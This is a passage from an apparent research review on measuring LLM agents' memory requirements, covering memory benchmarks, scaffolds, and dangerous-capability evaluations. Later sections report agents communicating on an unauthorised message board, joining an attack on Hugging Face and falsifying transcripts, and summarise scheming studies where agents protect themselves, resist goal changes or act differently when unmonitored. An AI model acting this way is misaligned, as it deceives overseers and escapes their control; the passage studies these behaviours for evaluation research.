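The last objection is decisive for those puzzles. The programs show that the models can reproduce the algorithm, perhaps from training, but not that they can carry it out for thousands of moves. Deliberate shortening also doesn't explain wrong moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but only after about 100 moves with ten. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models had the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and then failed to execute it. This explanation fits the results better than a lack of memory or a lack of a plan.

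*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason in writing before it answers. Each call received the strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model returned the next move and the new arrangement, which the software passed to the next call.

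The software also corrected errors. It asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more often wrong. If each vote is right with probability p, errors are independent and only one wrong answer competes, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

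If p is 0.999 and k is 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion steps, so a million steps in a row have a 99.9% chance of all being right. Without voting, the system would probably fail within the first few thousand moves. Real errors aren't fully independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

This amounts to a restart test at every step, and it gives an upper bound on the memory required. Twenty disks have 3^20 legal arrangements, or about 3.5 billion, so storing the current one takes 32 bits. Storing the previous move adds at most seven. The strategy therefore needs at most 39 bits carried between steps, and storing only a count of the moves made would reduce this to 20.

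The experiment doesn't test planning, because people supplied the strategy and decided what information to include in each call. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that choosing that information may be impossible in open-ended tasks, where nobody can write rules in advance for compressing the history into a short prompt. Without the history, the model also can't learn from what has happened so far.

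### How much an agent has to read

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLongBench*, measure a different requirement, the number of tokens a model has to go through to find and combine the evidence for an answer. They generated long logs of a game in which a simulated player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon using database searches and feedback on its guesses. The models under test read a log and answer questions about it. The researchers calculate the token count for each question from the log alone, so it doesn't depend on how well any model does.

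| Format of search results | What the question is about | Minimum tokens | GPT-4.1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lists | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Short lists | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Short lists | Search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Full lists | Search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

All the logs were about 128,000 tokens long, so the total length can't explain the differences. But these are only four averages, and the questions differ in other ways. Some ask for a count and others for an exact position in a list, so the number of tokens may not be the main cause.

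This minimum is not a memory requirement as defined here, because it rises if the log presents the same facts at greater length. It also assumes that the model starts searching the log only after it receives the question. An agent that knew in advance it would be asked how often a certain attribute appeared in the feedback, as one question does, could keep a running count, which takes ten bits for up to 1,000 rounds. The models also answer questions about someone else's game, so the benchmark tests how well they read a record rather than what they would rely on while playing.

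One version of the benchmark controls for knowledge in the model's weights by replacing all names and attributes with meaningless codes. On questions that require combining several lists, GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30 to 40% on shorter logs with the real names, and close to zero with the codes. Fang and colleagues infer that models had been using prior knowledge of Pokémon in place of some of the tracking. A memory test with familiar material can therefore overstate an agent's memory.

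### Tokens, bits and memory states

The number of memory states converts exactly into bits, but there is no fixed rate for converting tokens into either. A token from Gemma 3's vocabulary can carry up to 18 bits, but ordinary text carries far fewer per token because much of it is predictable. In the server example, the note "server 11" and a long paragraph that ends with the same number both identify which of 16 servers the agent should restart, so each provides four bits about the server.

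A limit in tokens therefore gives only a loose limit in bits. A 100-token note can hold up to 1,800 bits, so an agent that succeeds with one might need 1,800 bits or only four. Converting bits to tokens is also unreliable. Two tokens can hold 36 bits, but a model may be unable to use them that way, because it would have to invent a code in which arbitrary pairs of tokens stand for facts and then decode it correctly. In plain text, listing the positions of 20 disks takes at least 20 tokens, although the positions contain only 32 bits of information. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same token limit can allow one model a longer note than another.

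The size of a KV cache is an even worse measure. CodeLlama-2 7B's cache takes up about four million bits per token, but it contains no information about the past that isn't in the text.

A tester who needs a figure in bits can limit the agent to a fixed list of codes, as in the server example. The agent may do worse with codes than with a note in its own words, because it has to translate facts into codes and back again. The tester can check for this by comparing the agent's performance with codes to its performance with an ordinary written note that conveys the same facts.

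## How do notes, files and shared stores change the measured requirement?

In the server example, the tester limited the agent to a note of a few bits and counted every bit as the agent's memory. Agents in ordinary use are much less limited. They can write files, search databases and sometimes read what other agents have written, so they may need to remember very little themselves.

### Dividing memory between an agent and a notebook

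Suppose a goal requires N memory states, and the agent can read b bits in a notebook at every step. The notebook can be in 2^b conditions, so an agent with M internal states has at most M × 2^b combinations to work with. If that were less than N, the agent and its notebook together would reach the goal with fewer memory states than the goal requires, which is impossible. Therefore

M ≥ N / 2^b

Each bit in the notebook replaces at most one bit of the agent's internal memory. It replaces a full bit if the agent can rewrite the whole notebook at every step while it acts. The agent can then number the N memory states in binary, store b of the digits in the notebook and remember the rest.

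The dispatcher's office with 20 rooms requires 1,048,576 memory states, because the agent must know exactly which rooms it has done. If the notebook has tick boxes for some of the rooms, the agent only has to remember the others.

| Boxes in the notebook | Internal memory states | Internal bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 15 | 32 | 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |

The agent and the notebook together hold 20 bits in every row. The measured requirement is 20 bits if the tester counts the notebook as part of the agent, and the figure in the last column if the tester counts it as part of the environment. Both figures are correct, but neither is much use to a reader who doesn't know which choice the tester made.

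The saving is smaller if the agent can't see the whole notebook at once. Suppose each room has its own page, and the agent has to leaf through the pages one at a time after the dispatcher calls a room. It then has to remember the room until it reaches the right page, and this can take five bits of memory.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, gave a learning program a one-bit notebook and no other memory between steps. In one task, the program drove a cart along a row of five places, from the unloading place to the loading place and back. It couldn't see whether the cart was loaded, and the places in between looked the same in both directions. One bit is enough because the program can set it at the unloading place, clear it at the loading place, and drive towards the loading place whenever the bit is set.

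The program also needs a way to write. If changing a bit is a separate action, ten bits add only ten actions, but every change takes at least one step. If the program can rewrite the notebook while it moves, writing takes no extra steps, but the program has to choose among 1,024 times as many actions. Peshkin and colleagues used separate writing actions and tried two learning methods. In most runs, both found the shortest solution. When they added a second loading place where picking up a load brought a penalty, only one method still came close to the best strategy, although both had the same bit available.

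### What the agent still has to do

The agent or its scaffold has to decide what to write in a notebook, find the information again and work out what it means for the current situation. All of this takes time and actions.

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the losses at each of these stages using questions about logs from BabyAI, a simulated grid world. Each answer depended on a few known log entries. The model answered first from the original entries, then from a memory system's version of those entries, and finally from whatever the memory system retrieved.

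| Memory system | Original entries | The system's version of them | Entries the system found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| Mem1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

MemoryBank lost 20 percentage points, 19 of them in writing, while HippoRAG2 lost more in searching. The model also got 54% of the questions wrong when given the original entries, and better writing or searching would not have fixed those errors.

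An agent may also have the right information and not act on it. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested agents on office tasks that depended on facts from earlier sessions, some of which had since changed. In 55 sessions, a search of the agent's records returned the latest value, but GPT-4.1 mini used it in only 30 of them. The true number is probably a little higher, because a manual check showed that the scoring program missed some values the agent had reformatted. The search could also return old and new values together, with nothing to show which was current.

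Notes can also take up time without affecting what an agent does later. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulated vending-machine business, each run ended after at most 2,000 messages, so every note used up part of the run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long daily summary of sales, stock levels and whether the day had gone well, but never reread them. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped the model reason, as a chain of thought does. If so, swapping the stored summaries between two runs would change nothing, and measuring the size of the store would badly overestimate the agent's memory use.

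### How scaffolds store information

When a conversation approaches a set length, the software can have a model summarize the older messages and then replace them with the summary. Anthropic calls this compaction. The agent continues with the summary and the latest messages. The next summary covers the previous one, so a detail left out once is gone from the conversation. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten.

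The software can also delete old tool results, such as the full text of web pages, and leave everything else in place. The agent loses nothing permanently if it can fetch the page again. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes this option and a similar one for old reasoning. Deleting reasoning frees space but raises the cost, because the provider can't reuse its cached results for the text after the deletion.

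Other scaffolds give the agent commands to create, read, edit and delete files, and the agent decides when to use each one. Anthropic's memory tool works this way. The files remain after a session ends, but the agent needs a cue to read them.

A progress log is a file that passes information from one session to the next. Before a session ends, the agent records what it has finished, what it tried without success and what it intends to do next. The next session starts with an empty context window, and the agent is instructed to read the log first. Anthropic gives the example of a research agent that reads documents, takes notes and builds on its findings over several sessions. Such a log can contain planning state as well as a record of the past, so the agent can resume a plan after an overnight break.

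With retrieval, the software splits the records into short pieces and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the agent's query the same way and returns the closest pieces. This works for very large stores, but a search for "customer's address" can return an old address instead of the new one, because both are equally similar to the query. A fact store avoids this problem by keeping one entry per fact and overwriting it when the fact changes.

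Some developers instead train a model to maintain a fixed-size memory. The model reads a long text one part at a time. After each part, it rewrites its memory to include what it may need later, then discards the part it just read. This resembles a finite-state controller whose state is the memory text and whose update rule is the model, though even a short memory text can have an enormous number of possible states.

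Zhao and colleagues tested two systems of this type, MemAgent and Mem1, on questions about agents' logs. MemAgent answered 28% correctly and Mem1 12%, compared with 52% for Qwen3-32B with the whole log in its context window. The researchers ran all the memory systems on the same general-purpose models, so these scores may not apply to models trained to manage their own memory.

### When stored information helps

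Memory makes the most difference when the agent has no other way to get the information. Mishra and Mishra designed their tasks to ensure this. For example, an agent might learn the amount of a customer's refund in one session and have to pay it in a later one. A program checked that the amount didn't appear in the later session's inputs. Without memory, GPT-4.1 mini never succeeded at these tasks, though it completed 83 to 100% of tasks that didn't depend on earlier sessions.

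The table shows results for facts that had changed since the agent first learned them. Each range covers customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. The costs are for the simplest customer-support tasks.

| What the agent gets from earlier sessions | Success rate | Cost per session (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.046 |
| Full transcripts | 95–100% | 0.126 |
| Results of a search by similarity | 35–70% | 0.073 |
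| A summary, rewritten after each session | 70–100% | 0.095 |
| A fact store that overwrites old values | 75–100% | 0.066 |
| A fact store and search results | 50–80% | 0.111 |

Adding search results to the fact store made the agent worse, because the search brought back old values that the store had overwritten.

The quality of the software matters as much as the type of memory. In an earlier version, the "summary" was only a shortened text, and the agent succeeded in 0%, 15% and 0% of tasks in the three areas. When a language model wrote the summaries, these rates rose to 100%, 70% and 100%. Someone who tested only the first version could have concluded that summaries don't work for facts that change. Success rates with search also varied between agent models, from 30% to 95%, while those with the summary and the fact store stayed at 70% or above.

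*MemGUI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile apps, shows that agents can benefit from stored experience as well as stored facts. One agent, Agent-S2, stored tips and shortcuts from earlier sessions. It completed 18 of 40 tasks (45%) with them and 10 (25%) without them. When the researchers also removed its memory within the session, it became practically unusable.

The timing of a reminder can matter too. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second agent keeps a list of facts, tool results and unfinished sub-goals, and decides when to remind the main agent. Showing the main agent the whole list at every step helped, but gave less balanced results than selected reminders. Without the list, the second agent's advice was unreliable.

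### When the evidence already fits

If the context window still contains everything the agent needs, a memory system may only make the agent more likely to lose information. Zhao and colleagues wrote 2,496 questions about logs of agents doing tasks such as web browsing and software engineering, with an average log length of 57,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B answered 52% of the questions correctly when it read the whole log. With existing memory and retrieval systems, it answered 12% to 46% correctly.

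These questions came after the work was done, so the researchers also ran some of the systems inside working agents. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, an agent with its full history succeeded in 47.5% of games, compared with 30% for one that used the memory system Mem0. The researchers' own system, which records which events led to which and can search the log, did best. It succeeded in 51.5% of games and answered 57% of the questions correctly. In artificial logs of up to 128,000 tokens, it kept its accuracy, while models that read the whole log became considerably less accurate beyond 32,000 tokens. So whether an agent benefits from a memory system can change as its history gets longer.

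Fang and colleagues found much the same with their Pokémon logs. One memory system, MemoryOS, slightly improved the model's results at 32,000 tokens but worsened them on longer logs. Each clue in this game can rule out candidates that no other clue does, so a summary or search that misses one can make the right answer impossible to find. Models can't read much longer histories in full. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), whose histories exceed 100 million tokens, reports that a coding agent searching the history as files was more accurate than an improved retrieval system.

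Deleting text from the context window can help an agent more than storing it. In Anthropic's 2025 test on an internal set of search tasks, deleting old tool results improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and adding a memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. If both figures are relative to the same baseline score, the memory tool improved performance by about 8% over deletion alone (1.39/1.29). Anthropic gave no result for the memory tool by itself, so it might help more, or less, when nothing else clears the context window. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, deletion reduced the number of tokens by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have overflowed the window.

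Backlund and Petersson instead varied the size of the window, giving GPT-4o mini the last 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of its history. It ran the vending business worse with the larger windows, but this is weak evidence because there were only five runs per setting and results varied a lot between runs. The agent also had a scratchpad and two databases in every run, so the experiment doesn't show how much its notes contributed. It didn't use these tools noticeably more when the window was smaller, even though it then had more need to write things down.

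Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain why these businesses failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its context window had filled up. A typical failure began when a model had the correct delivery date, assumed the products had arrived because that date had come, and tried to stock them before they were there.

### Stale notes and copied errors

A note can be worse than no note if the agent relies on it too much. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tested small models (0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters) that could get the right answer from an authoritative tool. Without notes, they were right at least 98% of the time. When the researchers added an outdated note that contradicted the tool, the smallest model often followed the note. The larger ones did so once the note looked more plausible, for example because it seemed recent. Much larger models may handle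 outdated notes better, but Mishra and Mishra found that outdated records also hurt GPT-4.1 mini's performance. When they made 30% of the customer-support records out of date, the agent with both a fact store and a search scored 25 percentage points lower.

Stored records can also lead an agent to repeat its mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) studied agents that use stored records of past tasks as examples. If a record contains a mistake, the agent may copy it, and the software may then store the result as a new example. In tests with a driving agent, the researchers compared each method of selecting records with an error-free version of the same method. When the agent stored everything, or checked records only loosely, it fell further behind the error-free version over time. With strict checks, it did worse at first but caught up after about 2,000 tasks.

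An agent may relearn a bad rule after someone deletes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes agents that turn their experience into general rules. A bad rule leads to bad actions, which go into the agent's records, and the agent may derive the same rule again from those records. The researchers found that faulty rules tended to precede similar ones, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

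One proposal is to store only the records and outcomes. For each new task, the agent works out advice from the records, if it expects that to help, and then discards the advice. This reduces storage but requires more computation, as with the delivery robot that replans at every address. In simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 55% of the time with this method, compared with 43% when it stored rules, 42% when it stored records and 33% when it stored both. Bad records can still mislead the agent because they stay in memory.

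### The environment as a notebook

An agent can leave information in its environment without a special store. A reader who folds down the corner of a page doesn't have to remember the page number, and a coding agent can see from half-finished code what it was doing. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) call an observation an "artifact" if it guarantees that some other observation came earlier. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, an agent can drop at least one observation from that history without losing any information about what it will observe next.

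They also trained simple programs to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Each program could react only to its current observation, and its capacity was the number of weights it could adjust. A program with 16 weights per action collected more reward with the shortest path marked on the floor than one with 64 weights did without it. This is weak evidence of memory, because the path contained information about the goal that the program had never had.

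In a better test, the program's own movements left a trail that gradually faded. A program with 256 weights per action and a trail did at least as well as a larger one without a trail, though the evidence was statistically clear only at this size. The weights hold what a program has learned over its lifetime, so these figures can't be converted into a number of memory states. The method is still useful because a tester can run an agent with and without the traces of its earlier actions and measure how much more memory it needs without them.

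Traces like these can spoil a memory test. In early trials by Mishra and Mishra, some agents paid a refund immediately, although the customer had told them to wait. The refund was then already in the database at the start of the later session meant to test their memory, and the scoring program counted it as a success. The researchers changed the program to count only what the agent achieved during that session.

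### A message board nobody provided

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large set of hacking tests in which it intended every agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. In less than a week, they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, or about 60 per agent. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

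The board worked as a shared memory. Information stayed there after the agent that wrote it had stopped running, so agents that arrived later could build on what others had found. Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones its agents could not have reached separately.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents can carry only 20 bits from one step to the next. If they also share a board, each can use facts that don't fit in its own 20 bits, and the group can continue a project after any one agent stops. A memory test on one isolated agent would miss this shared memory. Limiting each agent's memory therefore doesn't limit the group's memory unless the tester also controls what the agents can exchange.

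Unlike stored activations, the messages were text that investigators could read afterwards. But an agent's log isn't always reliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. A tester who uses transcripts to work out what an agent wrote and read should check them against records that the agent can't change.

### What a result should name

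The same memory system can help one model and harm another. Wang and colleagues tested ExpeL, which stores rules learned from earlier tasks, with three models in simulated environments for household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate compared with an agent that has no memory of earlier tasks.

| Model | Household tasks | Shopping | Science |
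|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | −22.1 | +4.7 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | +17.6 | +11.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +24.0 | −4.7 | +7.1 |

Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since each is based on three repetitions, but the differences in household tasks are too large for that. With ExpeL, Llama-4-Scout's success rate on those tasks fell from 29% to 7%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's rose from 70% to 88%. No single number in this table can describe ExpeL's effect on agents or how well Llama-4-Scout uses stored rules.

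Researchers should therefore report the model, scaffold and environment with each result. The description of the scaffold should include the context window size, what the software deletes or summarises, what the agent can store and whether the store was empty at the start. The description of the environment should list the traces of earlier actions that the agent can see and any other agents that can write to the places it reads from. Researchers should also report the success rate without the store, because a high score with notes doesn't show that the agent needed them.

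In the vending business, for example, GPT-4o mini kept selling for 71 simulated days on average with a 30,000-token window, a scratchpad and two databases. The experiment tested the model with those tools in a simulation, so it doesn't support the general claim that GPT-4o mini can run a business for 71 days.

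## What could dangerous-capability evaluations test?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Testers have to choose a scaffold, a memory system and a token limit, and each choice affects the score, but people tend to treat the score as a fact about the model. To find out how much the score depends on memory, testers would have to change the agent's memory and keep the rest of the setup the same.

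### Time horizons and simulated attacks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the length of tasks that agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It runs each agent on each task six times and calculates the 50% horizon in much the same way as a no-CoT horizon, except that these agents can use tools and reason in writing.

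The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work on its own. It also hides how much an agent's results vary across tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are now too short for the best models. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

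METR's longer tasks probably require memory. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried, than like solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems. METR wouldn't count those problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time. But a task's length in hours doesn't measure how much the agent has to remember, since a short list of failed fixes might be enough. METR chooses a scaffold for each model using a small set of practice tasks and checks that the model had enough tokens. It doesn't report any runs in which only the agent's memory differed.

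The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

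With ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 11 to 60% for three successes and 31 to 83% for six, so the scores on The Last Ones don't establish that the newer version is better. Its success at Cooling Tower is further evidence that it is better.

AISI has also published RepliBench, which tests skills an agent would need to copy itself to other computers and run there without human help. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, includes it among tests that a model can do well on only if it keeps pursuing its goal. The paper adds that research using these tests hasn't established how many failures goal drift causes.

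When an agent replicates itself, the copy has the same weights as the original but starts with an empty context window. The copy can continue the original's project only if it gets some record of that project or can work out what to do from its surroundings. A tester could therefore compare copies that receive the original's notes with copies that receive only the weights and the standard instructions.

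### More tokens, but the same memory

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) varied the token budget, which covers everything the model reads and writes during a run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual.

The effect of a larger token budget depended on the benchmark. On difficult maths problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the success rate by about 12 percentage points on average, though there were only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. All ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, probably because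 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too weak to get further and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

In another set of tests, AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when given larger token budgets. A low token limit affects longer tasks most. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. The Last Ones takes a human expert about 20 hours, so an agent that fails at it may only have run out of tokens.

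These experiments varied how much work an agent could do, but not how its memory worked. In the main experiment, the software summarized earlier turns whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, for every model and budget. A success on a longer run therefore gives a loose upper bound on the memory required, which is about 130,000 tokens of context plus whatever the agent had left in its environment.

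McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short runs that together used the same number of tokens. The short runs shared no memory, and a task counted as solved if any of them solved it. Humanity's Last Exam consists of separate questions, while the other three benchmarks have the agent work with tools over many turns.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs became better |
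|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

On the three benchmarks with tools, continuing one run was better than starting afresh unless the total budget was large. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run even at the largest budget. The agents may have benefited from remembering their earlier work, or the short runs, which each had only a tenth of the tokens, may have ended before the agents could finish. To separate these explanations, a tester could let one run continue with its full budget but erase the agent's memory at intervals.

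### A test with three factors

Such a test should start with a task that some model can complete at least sometimes when it has everything it needs. Otherwise, taking away memory can't lower the score. The task should have many steps, a way to check each one, and some early information that matters later. The Last Ones has scores for each of its 32 steps, but full runs would use a lot of tokens. A tester needs about 90 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70%. At 100 million tokens per run, comparing two conditions would take up to 18 billion tokens. Testing sections of the attack, each starting from a saved state of the network, would take fewer.

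The tester could then vary three things separately:

- **Unwritten computation.** The model either has to choose its next action immediately or can reason in writing first. In both cases, the software deletes any written reasoning after each action, because it would otherwise also serve as memory.
- **Carried context.** The model always sees its instructions and the latest observation. From earlier steps it gets nothing, a short note of limited length, or the full history.
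- **External memory.** The agent has no store, or it has files that it can write, search and read, with an instruction to check them.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. Repeating the short-note condition with different limits would estimate the requirement curve.

All 12 conditions should allow the same number of actions. If they allow the same number of tokens, the agent with the full history gets fewer steps because it reads more at each one. With a budget of 10 million tokens, an agent that reads 100,000 tokens per step can take only 100 steps, while one that reads 5,000 can take 2,000. An agent with less memory could then do better just because it had more attempts. The tester also has to check the simulated computers for files the agent has left there.

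The factors may interact. Suppose removing the notes makes little difference when the model can reason in writing, but a large difference when it can't. The agent is then probably working out its plan again at each step, and needs the notes only when it can't reason in writing. A test that removed one thing at a time from a fully equipped agent would miss this interaction.

Each harmful task should have a harmless partner with the same number of steps, similar tools and the same amount of information to carry forward. Finding and repairing a fault in an office network might be a suitable partner for a simulated attack. Skilled people should try both tasks first to check that they are similarly difficult. If a model then does much worse on the harmful task with the same memory, a lack of memory probably isn't the cause. The model may be refusing, missing some specialised knowledge or failing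 on purpose.

The people in METR's tests remember what they have done, so they aren't a fair baseline for an agent whose software erases everything except a note. A closer match would be a relay of experts, each of whom sees only the previous expert's note. If the relay succeeds, a note of that length is enough for the task, even if the model can't use one. If it fails, better notes might still have worked.

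The tester should write down what each result would imply before running the test, including how large a difference would count. Here is one possible version:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does much worse without written reasoning, even with the full history | It can't work out the next action without writing | Filler tokens or a repeated question |
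| It does worse without carried context but recovers with a store | The task requires memory, and a store can supply it | Smaller stores |
| It does worse without carried context and doesn't recover with a store | It writes poor notes or can't find them again | An ideal note written by the tester |
| None of the three factors makes a difference | The task requires little memory, or information is leaking | Erasing the traces of earlier actions |
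| It fails in every condition | The test can't separate a lack of memory from other problems | The harmless task and a larger token budget |

### Staying with a goal

An agent can have all the information it needs and still stop pursuing its goal. Arike and colleagues call this goal drift and measured it in four models from 2024. Each model managed a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each three-month step, the model received prices, news and emails and could trade shares. Some shares suited its assigned goal, and the others suited a competing one.

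The drift score compares a test run with a baseline run with no competing pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right shares in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

In one test, agents received emails and news articles for 30 steps that argued for the competing goal but never told them to switch. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, drifted the most from the profit goal. Telling an agent firmly that its assigned goal was its only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

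In another test, the agent had instructions to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards reducing emissions, and then switch back. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, and drift generally increased with its length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some of which had a profit phase of about 90,000 tokens. But in the hardest version, which also included the emails and articles, it often failed to sell the shares it already had, with a drift score of 0.72. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

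The agents' goal stayed in their instructions throughout, so they hadn't lost it. When the researchers replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the models drifted much less, so the distance between the instructions and the decision wasn't the main cause. When they emptied the context window before the switch but left the instructions and the shares in place, a longer first phase no longer led to more drift.

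The agents had apparently been imitating their own past actions, much as models in the running-total experiment did worse when their history contained errors. Giving an agent more memory can therefore make it follow its goal less closely. Arike and colleagues call their more direct evidence for imitation suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. They also advise against using their tests to compare newer models, since the tests were already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

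To test whether an agent can keep a goal by itself, the tester would have to remove the goal from the permanent instructions. The tester could state the goal in the first session, then compare later sessions in which it appears in the instructions, only in the agent's notes, or nowhere. The last condition shows how much of the behaviour comes from the model's training or from clues in the environment. The tester should also score which goal the agent pursues separately from how well it pursues it, because an agent may keep trying to reach the original goal and fail, or work skilfully towards a different one.

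### Tools and hidden aims

An evaluation may also test for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues aims that its developers or users don't want. Elstner and colleagues built realistic settings in which an agent could protect itself, gain resources or prevent changes to its goals. Without special encouragement, the models almost never schemed, and the only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had a scheming rate of 3% in one setting. Prompts that the researchers wrote to encourage goal-directed behaviour could produce high rates of scheming, but text taken from the prompts of real products rarely did.

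Removing one tool could reduce the scheming rate from 59% to 7%. Ordinary rates were close to zero, so the 59% must come from a setup that strongly encouraged scheming. The tool may have given the model the means to act, information, or a hint about what to do, so the drop doesn't mean that the model's aims changed. A tester could check by giving the agent a tool that looks the same but doesn't work. If the agent still tries to use it, removing the original tool had stopped the action rather than the attempt. The same comparison could test whether an agent schemes more when it has a notes tool for leaving itself messages.

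In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 400 scenarios. They varied whether the agent had a long-term goal, whether failure had consequences for it, how many hints it got and whether it thought anyone was watching. They didn't vary its memory, but they suggest that future work study persistent memory to see whether an agent's covert strategy stays consistent across sessions.

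Adding a long-term goal had the largest effect. The models schemed in 22–32% of runs with none of these factors present, and adding the goal raised the rate to 74–81% for four of them. Telling the agent that someone was monitoring its actions but not its reasoning also increased the rate for several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which went from 63% to 69%.

The absolute rates are much less reliable than these comparisons. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it during a trial, so the scenarios are unusually likely to produce scheming. Their automatic monitor also did worse than its headline score of over 90% suggests. Measured against human judgments, it caught every case of scheming, and 83.03% of its alarms were correct. Its overall accuracy was also 83.03%, and would have been higher if it had correctly cleared even one run. The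 monitor must therefore have raised an alarm for every run in the comparison, including the roughly 17% in which people saw no scheming.

One small study, *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025), did vary what agents could remember. One model recommended restaurants to another and earned a commission if the second model chose the wrong one. In some conditions, both models could see their earlier conversations. When instructed to deceive, GPT-4o did worse without this history, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in every condition. But both models gained or lost their memory together, so GPT-4o's drop may be due to the victim's memory rather than the deceiver's.

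### The case against episodic memory

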